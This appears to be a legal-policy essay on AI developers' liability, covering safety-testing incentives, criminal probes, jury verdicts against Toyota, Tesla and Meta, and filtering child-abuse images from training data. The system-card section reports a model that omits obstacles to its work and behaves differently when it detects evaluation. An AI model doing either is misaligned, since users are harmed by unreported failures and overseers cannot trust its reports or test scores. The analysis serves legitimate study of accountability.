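The company does best by staying ignorant, but only because the fix is expensive. If the fix cost $10 million, testing and fixing would be the cheapest choice, so the objection is strongest for flaws that are expensive to repair.

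Victims can sue for negligence over the missing test, but in the example the company would prefer to test and fix only if each victim had a better than 80% chance of winning. That is a lot to expect, because the victim must show that the test would have revealed the flaw and that a fix would have prevented the injury. Researchers can sometimes get the missing result by testing the model later, if the company has kept a copy.

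Punitive damages for deliberate ignorance would work better. If juries could add the same $10 million when a company avoided the test, never testing would cost an expected $45 million even at a 30% chance of losing, so the company would test and fix what it found. There is some precedent in *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), where a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against a tampon maker that had tested too little for infection despite customer complaints.

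Legislators can also require developers to test their models. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Every large developer then has test results on file, so having them no longer puts a careful company at a disadvantage. But officials can only require tests for the hazards they have thought of. The law could also keep test results out of court, as American law already does with evidence of many repairs made after an accident. That would encourage candor, but injured people would lose their best proof.

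### A flaw disclosed at launch

Many developers publish unfavorable results in a system card, a document released with a model to describe its tests and known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) disclosed that in two tests the new models were more likely than their predecessor to fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

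Suppose a clinic uses GPT-6.2 Astra in a different application to summarize patients' records. The model cannot open a file of allergies and does not report this, and a patient receives the wrong drug. The disclosure would prove that OpenAI knew of the tendency, though not that it knew of any danger to this patient. It would also help OpenAI show that it had tested for the problem, told customers and reduced it in its own product. The patient would probably ask why other applications did not get the same instructions. The company that built the clinic's application would also have difficulty defending itself, because the disclosure gave it notice of the tendency. Patients have no reason to read a system card, so a warning there could protect them only if the application company or the clinic acted on it.

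The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review, also reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. This makes good test results less reassuring. A developer that has noticed its model behaving differently during tests knows that the scores may understate the danger, and would be unwise to rely on them alone as evidence that it had no reason to worry.

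### When the fault could be criminal

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, trace the rule that American companies can commit crimes to a 1909 Supreme Court decision against a railroad. Federal courts generally hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. For serious offenses, many states follow the Model Penal Code, which requires that the board or a senior manager authorized or recklessly tolerated the crime. Britain has a separate offense of corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors must prove a gross failure in how senior managers ran the organization, but they don't have to prove that any one executive was personally guilty.

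Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts also look for evidence of human fault in the AI system's own behavior, using its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent and its safety features as a proxy for care. Safety features are good evidence of what a developer chose to do, but the system's goals are poor evidence of the developer's intent, because a model can pursue a goal that nobody at the company wanted.

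Prosecutions of companies for reckless or negligent killing are rare. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers whose Pinto caught fire after another vehicle hit it from behind. In 2020 the utility PG&E pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. It was fined about $3.5 million, a trivial amount for a company of its size.

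Words alone can support a manslaughter conviction. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend by phone to get back into a truck filling with carbon monoxide. If the same words had come from a chatbot, prosecutors would have to show that a person at the company had recklessly released the model or left it running, and that this decision caused the death.

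On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports Uthmeier's accusation that the chatbot gave the suspect tactical advice on weapons, timing and location. The suspect is charged with killing two people and injuring six.

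Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person, according to his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). He relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats to harm themselves or others and on reporting crimes to the police. They also subpoenaed organizational charts from three dates, including the day of the shooting, which could help show who was responsible for those policies.

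On the public evidence, the theory faces a serious obstacle because Florida generally requires an accomplice to intend that the crime take place, and Uthmeier has not publicly identified anyone at OpenAI who knew of the plan. OpenAI says it found an account believed to be the suspect's only after learning of the shooting, and then gave the information to the police, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would not require intent to kill, but prosecutors would still have to prove something close to recklessness and show that it caused the deaths.

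Uthmeier sued OpenAI in a separate civil case on June 1. In September he called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). The proposal includes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. He may be proposing these penalties because he doubts that existing law covers OpenAI's conduct. On September 29, Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described the investigation as one that could lead to criminal charges. No charges against OpenAI appear to have been filed by early December 2026.

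## What juries have decided about software and platform design

As of early December 2026, no American jury appears to have decided how much fault an AI developer bears for a chatbot that injured someone. The closest evidence comes from four trials over cars and social media platforms.

| Trial | Worst conduct the jury found | Compensation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013) | Reckless disregard | $3 million | None, because the parties settled |
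| *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) | Gross negligence or intentional misconduct | $129 million, of which Tesla owes 33% | $200 million |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* (2026) | Malice, oppression or fraud | $3 million | $3 million |
| *New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) | Violations of a consumer-protection law | None | $375 million |

Toyota settled before any appeal. Tesla, Meta and Google are contesting the later verdicts, so the sums may change.

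### Toyota's throttle software

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway when, by her account, her 2005 Toyota Camry sped up and the brakes failed to stop it. She pulled the parking brake, but the car hit an embankment. Bookout was seriously hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

In that Camry, software reads the position of the accelerator pedal and controls how far the throttle opens to let air into the engine. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, spent months reading the source code. He testified that one corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that managed the throttle while the rest of the system kept running. The throttle could then stay open, and Toyota's backup checks might not detect the failure. Barr also found many breaches of common coding rules for cars, and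 pointed to a Toyota document that described the engine software as "spaghetti-like".

Toyota relied on a federal study in which NASA engineers found no electronic fault that could cause dangerous acceleration. Barr replied that NASA had wrongly believed the car's memory was protected against corrupted bits. He could not show that the fault had occurred in Bookout's car, because it would have left no trace.

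In October 2013 the jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for the rights of others, which allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages. The parties settled on confidential terms before the punitive damages phase began. Oklahoma generally limits punitive damages for reckless disregard to the amount of the actual damages, so Toyota may have been more worried about the hundreds of similar suits, which it began trying to settle that December.

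The finding of recklessness rested largely on evidence of poor engineering. A warning about a particular hazard would be stronger proof that a company knew people were in danger than bad code and one engineer's complaint about it. The case settled, so no appeals court considered whether the evidence was enough to support the finding.

### Autopilot on the wrong road

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed. He had pressed the accelerator to go 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. When he dropped his phone and reached for it, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion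 for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it did not sound an alert or brake.

The plaintiffs criticized the design on three grounds. Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them turn it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane road where McGee crashed. General Motors already restricted its own system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive and that the car should have braked for the SUV.

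In three months, McGee's car had shut him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattentive driving. He often regained access by pulling over, putting the car in park and then driving on. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' experts, proposed disabling automatic steering for a week after three such shutouts.

Tesla had also received an official warning. After investigating a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not add that limit to McGee's car.

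The claims that went to trial were strict liability claims over design and warnings, so the jurors could hold Tesla liable without finding it negligent. To award punitive damages, they needed clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) summarizes the jury instructions, which defined intentional misconduct as knowing that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable, and going ahead anyway. They defined gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it amounted to "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety. Gross negligence in Florida is therefore much closer to recklessness than to ordinary carelessness.

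On August 1, 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla's share of those awards was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

### Why one Autopilot case allowed punishment and another did not

About five months before the verdict, a Florida appeals court refused in *Tesla v. Banner* to let another plaintiff seek punitive damages over an Autopilot crash. The court described the features as "state-of-the-art" and noted that they complied with industry standards. Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over *Benavides*, did not follow that decision. She explained that the plaintiffs in her case had evidence, seemingly missing from *Banner*, that Tesla knew of the danger, that other manufacturers had avoided it, and that Tesla could have fixed it.

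Tesla (2025) replied, in its motion to overturn the verdict, that the two records were practically identical and that a federal court applying Florida law had to reach the same result as the state court. It also argued that the main evidence for punitive damages had been discredited at trial, including the safety board's report, an accusation that Tesla had hidden crash data, and Elon Musk's statements about self-driving cars. Tesla had reason to complain about some of this evidence, because Judge Bloom had rejected the claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed data in bad faith, and Hanson Bridgett reports that she criticized the plaintiffs for taking Musk's statements out of context.

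Tesla blamed McGee alone. It stressed that he was speeding, that his foot was on the accelerator, and that the car had repeatedly issued instructions for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. It also said that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances.

That last argument is a good answer to the complaint about braking, but not to the complaint that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. Causation is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs, because McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. One of their experts, Mary Cummings, believed that Autopilot makes drivers complacent, but conceded that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot.

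Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Business groups supported Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) emphasizes that the jury found McGee primarily responsible. But the jury's finding of gross negligence is separate from its division of responsibility, so a company that caused a third of an injury can still have been reckless.

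The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that companies will abandon new safety features if juries punish them for not adding more. It also points out that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane might brake for hazards that are not there and be hit from behind. This is a fair objection to juries second-guessing how engineers balanced two dangers. It is less convincing when the missing precaution was to disable a feature where the company's own manual said not to use it.

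The size of the punitive award may be easier to challenge. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla contends that the cap should be based only on the compensatory damages it owes, which would limit the award to about $128 million. If the cap is based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit is $387 million and the award is within it. Tesla also argues that the Constitution limits the award to the amount of compensatory damages it owes.

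### *K.G.M. v. Meta* and the road from negligence to malice

K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley, began using YouTube at six and joined Instagram a few years later. She was 20 when the case went to trial in Los Angeles, and said that compulsive use of the platforms had contributed to her depression and anxiety. Her lawyers criticized endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and filters that altered her face in photos. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as the remaining defendants.

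The jurors saw internal documents. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), one Meta document said that to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as "tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users, but they don't prove that it knew the platform would hurt them. In his closing argument, Kaley's lawyer Mark Lanier used other documents to argue that senior officials at Meta and Google had known about the harm.

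Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that young users' safety had always been a priority. Meta attributed Kaley's difficulties to her home life and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube's lawyers compared the platform to television and said she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Both companies pointed to the safety tools they offered.

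Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products, so the jurors considered negligence. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked them whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether this was a "substantial factor" in harming K.G.M. The remaining questions were whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was dangerous to minors and that users would not realize it, whether Meta failed to warn users when a reasonable company would have, and whether that failure was also a substantial factor in the harm. The jurors answered yes to every question, and gave the same answers about YouTube.

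Those answers do not establish what either company actually knew, because a jury could answer yes to "knew or should have known" by finding only that the company should have known. The malice finding came from a separate question, which required stronger proof that policymakers at each company had knowingly disregarded a probable danger.

The jury found that both companies met that standard. Kaley could tie the evidence to people who set policy more easily than many plaintiffs can, because some of the documents described the views of Zuckerberg and other executives. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, also testified, so the jurors could judge their explanations directly.

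The jury reached its verdict on March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed, one more than California requires. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and Google for 30%. After hearing more evidence, it added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google.

Meta takes in $2.1 million in less than ten minutes, so this award alone would not change its behavior. But the trial was a test case for about 2,000 others. If each of those plaintiffs won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion, although many may have weaker evidence or less serious injuries.

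### Judge Kuhl's order of June 2026

Both companies asked Judge Kuhl to reject the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on June 9. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from Kaley's lawyers, quotes her conclusion that substantial evidence showed a "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights and safety of Instagram's minor users. She also found that Meta had never adequately warned minors about harms from the design features.

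She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Google's YouTube had "prioritized its own profits over the safety concerns of its minor users". This finding is weaker than the one about Meta, because every company weighs profit against safety, and a company can put too much weight on profit without realizing that serious injury is probable. An appeals court might therefore uphold the punitive award against Meta but examine the one against Google more closely.

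Kuhl could have rejected the verdict outright only if she found that no substantial evidence supported it. That test favors the winning side and didn't require her to agree with the jury. But a California judge may weigh the evidence independently when deciding whether to grant a new trial, so her refusal to grant one gives the verdict some additional support.

The companies also invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Kuhl held that it did not bar the claims, because the jury could find the design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her. Kuhl had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction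 Case* (2026).

According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Meta argues that Kaley became addicted to material from other people, such as photos, messages and likes. This argument has substance, because nobody would scroll endlessly through an empty feed. But design can still matter separately from content. If two feeds contain the same posts and only one loads them continuously, a jury could blame that feed's design for hours of use that the other would not have caused.

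Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, and YouTube followed on July 13. Meta expects the appeals court to hold that the lawsuit improperly avoids Section 230 and the First Amendment. YouTube still insists that it is not social media, according to The Next Web's *YouTube appeals the social media addiction verdict, arguing it isn't social media*. That argument may affect how its features compare with Instagram's, but the jurors' questions about negligence were not limited to social media.

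The California appeals appear undecided as of early December 2026. The lawyers expected a second test case to begin in July, but in September the parties were still arguing over the evidence for the next trials, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. One dispute was whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes. That evidence could affect what jurors decide caused a plaintiff's harm, even if the companies' conduct was equally blameworthy in every case.

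### New Mexico's case about what Meta told the public

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company had misled the public about the safety of Facebook and Instagram and had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. The state did not have to prove that a particular child had developed a particular illness. State investigators had gone undercover to show how predators used the platforms. At trial, the state also used internal messages and expert testimony to argue that Meta had repeatedly ignored warnings, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026).

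On March 24, 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks and less than a day of deliberation, the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations.

Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that the jury determined that Meta "knowingly harmed children's mental health" and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation. The New Mexico statute forbids companies from knowingly making false or misleading statements, and the state's highest court has held that a company can meet the knowledge requirement if reasonable diligence would have revealed the problem. Civil penalties require a willful violation, but this refers to a willful unfair or deceptive practice, not an intentional injury. The verdict therefore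 should not be read as a finding that Meta was practically certain a particular child would be hurt.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided the nuisance claim without a jury. On August 6 he found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports his finding that Meta had intentionally used features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. That finding supports the conclusion that Meta intended to use the features, but showing that it intended to make children ill would require more proof.

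Meta must pay $567 million over five years, including $420 million for treatment. The jury's penalties bring the total to $942 million. Biedscheid also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, mandatory warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, according to PBS. He set no deadline for these changes. Meta is contesting the verdict and his ruling.

### Meta's settlement with the states

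A federal trial of similar claims began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of violating their consumer-protection laws, while 29 states accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. On August 26, after about a week of testimony, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) values that agreement at up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion.

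Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and another $4.91 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payouts. Meta also agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers and an overnight block that only a parent can lift. It has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, arguing that teenagers will move to another app if only one restricts them.

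The agreement was subject to court approval when the parties announced it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to News From The States, and the jury never reached a verdict, so the settlement adds no finding of negligence, recklessness or knowledge. Companies settle to avoid uncertainty and bad publicity, not only because they expect to lose. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits, but courts will generally not let them use the settlement to prove that Meta was at fault.

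Tennessee had been trying its own case before a jury since July, and that case also ended in a settlement, according to Hall (2026) in *Internal Meta documents were at the center*. The testimony shows how mixed evidence of a company's state of mind can be. A former executive said Zuckerberg had brushed aside her concerns about filters that imitated cosmetic surgery, but also that Meta's employees were generally well intentioned (Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*). Another executive could not rule out that Instagram was addictive but believed the evidence showed only "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). A jury could have interpreted that answer as an honest scientific disagreement or as the company's use of a more convenient term.

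### What made careless design punishable

Juries don't explain their verdicts, so any account of what persuaded them is partly a guess. These cases are also a poor sample of all software failures, since strong claims often settle and courts dismiss many weak ones. Some claims also fail at trial, as in 2023, when Tesla won a California case over another fatal Autopilot crash.

The comparison between *Banner* and *Benavides* is the most useful, because the technology was similar and the judges explained what they considered important. Evidence that Tesla could have made Autopilot safer would support a claim of defective design. Its failure to do so could also show conscious disregard if there was evidence that it had received a specific warning and had a workable remedy that a competitor already used. The plaintiffs also alleged that Tesla's motive was to keep collecting driving data to improve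 its product.

In *K.G.M.*, this rested largely on what senior people knew. Meta would have struggled to present its appeal to young users as an unexpected side effect when its own documents discussed how to attract them. Bad motives are not required, however. A company that sincerely believes its product does more good than harm can still consciously disregard a serious danger, particularly if it neither warns users nor tries an inexpensive precaution.

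General warnings and optional safety tools did not protect Tesla or Meta from liability. Tesla's manual prohibited uses that its software allowed, and Meta's parental controls did not change the default experience for children whose parents never used them. Warnings helped OpenAI more in *Walters*, but nobody was physically hurt in that case. A jury is likely to expect more of a company that can predict that people will ignore its warning and be seriously hurt.

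### When nobody wrote the harmful output

Proof that a company deliberately released a language model is much weaker evidence of fault than proof that Meta deliberately built an endless feed. The feed behaves as its designers intended every time someone opens the app, whereas a model may give millions of harmless answers before encouraging one person to hurt themselves, and no employee will have written or approved the harmful answer. The plaintiff would also need test results, complaints or other evidence that people at the company knew how the model could behave.

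*Bookout* makes it harder for developers to argue that they cannot be reckless about behavior nobody intended. Toyota's programmers did not write an instruction to ignore the brake, but the plaintiffs faulted Toyota for the conditions that allowed a dangerous failure and for the lack of a reliable backup. Lawyers could make a similar argument about a chatbot whose only protection is its trained tendency to refuse, for example by showing that a separate filter would have caught the dangerous reply.

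The evidence in a case about a language model would be different, though. Barr could read Toyota's source code and describe how a particular fault might spread, but experts usually cannot identify the weights responsible for a sentence a language model wrote. A chatbot conversation does leave a transcript, whereas the fault Barr described would have left no trace. An injured user's family can therefore often prove exactly what the model wrote, but then struggle to prove which of the developer's choices caused it.

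*Benavides* offers a way around part of that problem. The plaintiffs did not need to explain every calculation inside Autopilot, because they could challenge the human decision to let it operate on an unsuitable road. A chatbot developer similarly decides whether children can use the model, how long a conversation can last, and what happens after a user triggers repeated warnings. McGee could regain Autopilot by briefly parking, much as a chatbot user might be able to resume a dangerous conversation in a new window immediately after the chatbot ends it.

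*K.G.M.* is less helpful to a family suing over what a chatbot said. Judge Kuhl could tell the jurors to ignore what Kaley had watched and consider only how the platforms delivered it. If a chatbot coached someone toward suicide, jurors could hardly decide the case without reading what it wrote. The verdict is a closer precedent for claims about notifications, missing age checks or features that keep people talking, where the plaintiff can argue that the design caused harm regardless of what the chatbot said.

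New Mexico's approach may be the easiest to apply to AI developers, because it compares what a company told the public with what its employees knew. If a developer advertised a model as safe for teenagers after its own tests had shown otherwise, the state would need the advertisement, the test results and the dates of both, but would not need to explain how training produced the failures.

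## Training on data that was not filtered for harmful content

A developer's earliest chance to prevent harmful outputs is when it chooses the training data. A developer that leaves sexual images of children in the data may be committing a crime just by storing them. Possessing technical material that could help someone make a weapon is usually legal, so an injured person would have to argue that a careful developer would have removed it.

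### Where filtering can happen

Most large datasets begin with a crawl, in which software follows links across the web and copies what it finds. A developer extracts text, or images and their captions, and can then remove unwanted material in several ways.

Blocking whole websites costs almost nothing, but it misses harmful material on ordinary sites. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that some of the abuse images in one dataset came from mainstream social media.

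Developers can also check images against lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from known illegal images of child abuse. Child-protection groups, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), keep these lists. A cryptographic hash matches only an exact copy of a file. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or lightly edited copies, but produces some false matches. Both methods take little computing power, but neither can detect images that are not already on a list.

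A classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item is to be harmful, can catch new material. The developer removes items that score above a chosen threshold, and lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but discards more harmless ones. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 ways of detecting children in images. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. The most accurate methods needed a lot of computing power.

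Removing duplicates takes few resources and makes a model less likely to memorize repeated items, but it leaves one copy of each, including the harmful ones.

People can review the images that software flags, but not the whole dataset. At one second per image, one person would need about 185 years without a break to look at 5.85 billion images. Random samples are likely to miss very rare material. If a dataset of that size contained 1,000 illegal images, a random sample of a million would have only about a one-in-six chance of including any of them.

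### The images in LAION-5B

Those figures are close to the real ones for LAION-5B, a dataset that the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. The dataset listed about 5.85 billion links to images, with their captions. LAION did not distribute the images, so developers had to download them from the links. Developers used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. He combined both kinds of hash matching with classifiers and a search for images that resembled known ones, which could reveal abuse images that were on no list. The researchers did not view the abuse images and relied on child-protection groups to confirm matches. According to 404 Media, they found 3,226 suspected instances,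 and outside organizations validated 1,008 of them. They had examined about 32 million entries and thought the count was probably "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from British and Canadian child-protection groups, as well as hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, or about four in every 10 million. LAION calls this an upper bound on links to material the groups knew about, since many of the links were probably dead. The dataset may have contained more illegal images, because a hash list can identify only images that someone has already reported.

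LAION had tried to keep such images out, and its August 2021 announcement of an earlier dataset described filters for this purpose. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a discussion on the AI site Hugging Face, a LAION member wrote that LAION could not filter out every example without hiring people to review each image, and that it probably did not have all of NCMEC's hashes.

But LAION already had a useful warning sign in its classifier scores, which estimated how likely each image was to be unsafe. The vast majority of the images LAION later matched had scored above 0.99 out of 1. For the new version, LAION removed images that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords. This eliminated about 65 million entries, roughly 29,000 for every matched link but only 1.1% of the dataset.

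Thiel recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). In August 2024, the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

### Who knowingly possessed the images

Section 2252A of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* makes it a federal crime to "knowingly" possess material that contains an image of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence for a first offense is 10 years in prison, or 20 if the child was under 12. In 1994 the Supreme Court interpreted a neighboring section to require knowledge that the person shown was a minor. Carelessness is therefore not enough to convict a developer of possession, although courts may treat willful blindness as knowledge.

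Suppose a company downloaded all of LAION-5B and trained a model on it in 2022. Thiel said that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures, according to a 404 Media article that the AI Incident Database reposted. But a company that trusted LAION's filters would not have known it had these images. Prosecutors might argue that anyone who copies billions of web images must realize some are illegal. That would be a reasonable basis for an investigation, but a sincere belief that the filters had worked would be a good defense.

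Once its staff read Thiel's report, the company has strong reason to believe that it possesses the images, if they are still on its servers. Deleting them would not alter the finished model. The federal definition of an image includes stored data that can be converted into one, so a prosecutor could argue that a model contains an abuse image if it can reproduce that image. No court appears to have accepted that theory, and image models cannot reproduce most of their training data.

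A company that trained on an old copy of the dataset in late 2024 would have more trouble denying knowledge. LAION had urged everyone to delete or clean their copies, and by then anyone could find and remove the matched links by comparing an old copy with the new version. If managers knew this and decided not to check, they would probably meet the test for willful blindness. Much would still depend on when the company downloaded the images, because one that saved them in 2022 probably still had the illegal ones, while one that followed the old links in 2024 might have found few of them still working.

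The clearest case is a company that scans its data, finds matches and trains anyway. If the matches are exact and the list is reliable, its staff know what they have. With a looser perceptual match, they could doubt any single result but could hardly believe that a thousand were all mistakes. The statute protects people who promptly destroy or report what they find, but only if they had fewer than three images. A developer that finds hundreds cannot use this defense even if it reports them the same day, although prosecutors would have little reason to charge a company that reported so quickly. As of early December 2026, no American prosecutor appears to have charged a developer over images in its training data.

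The same statute lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for compensation and punitive damages. If a company knowingly kept a victim's image, the victim could sue without proving that the model ever produced anything harmful.

These rules can discourage developers from checking their data, just as they can discourage safety tests. The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) would reduce that risk. It would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for finding, removing and reporting abuse images in scraped datasets. Nobody could sue a developer over screening that followed the guidelines, unless the developer was grossly negligent, reckless or worse. This would protect a careful company from a lawsuit over one missed image, but not a company that never searched. BillTrack50's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress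 since the bill went to committee in July 2025, and like the AI LEAD Act it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

### What Amazon and others have reported

NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports of suspected abuse material in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). The vast majority came from Amazon. The company had found the material in data it was preparing for AI training, and says it removed it before training its models.

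Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that all 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of 2025 came from matching training data to hashes of known images. Many people had assumed that the reports concerned AI-generated images. Amazon set its matching threshold so loosely that, by its own account, a high percentage of the reports were false positives, so the number of reports doesn't show how many illegal images it collected.

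A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning a dataset, because losing some harmless pictures hardly matters, but it is less helpful to investigators. NCMEC could not act on the reports because Amazon did not state where the images came from. Amazon says it got the data from outside sources, did not have those details, and warned NCMEC about this in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*.

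Google and OpenAI also scan their training data and have reported suspected abuse images. Meta and Anthropic scan theirs too. Anthropic says it has not reported any from its training data, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. A developer that skips the scan today does less than its largest competitors say they do. Scanning may have been less common when older models were trained. A data scientist at Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, said requests for help with cleaning datasets had increased sharply in the previous year.

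### Removing dangerous knowledge

Hash lists cannot filter out dangerous technical knowledge, because the same facts can appear in many different textbooks, papers and forum posts. Developers have to use keywords and classifiers instead, and until recently there was little public evidence that these methods worked.

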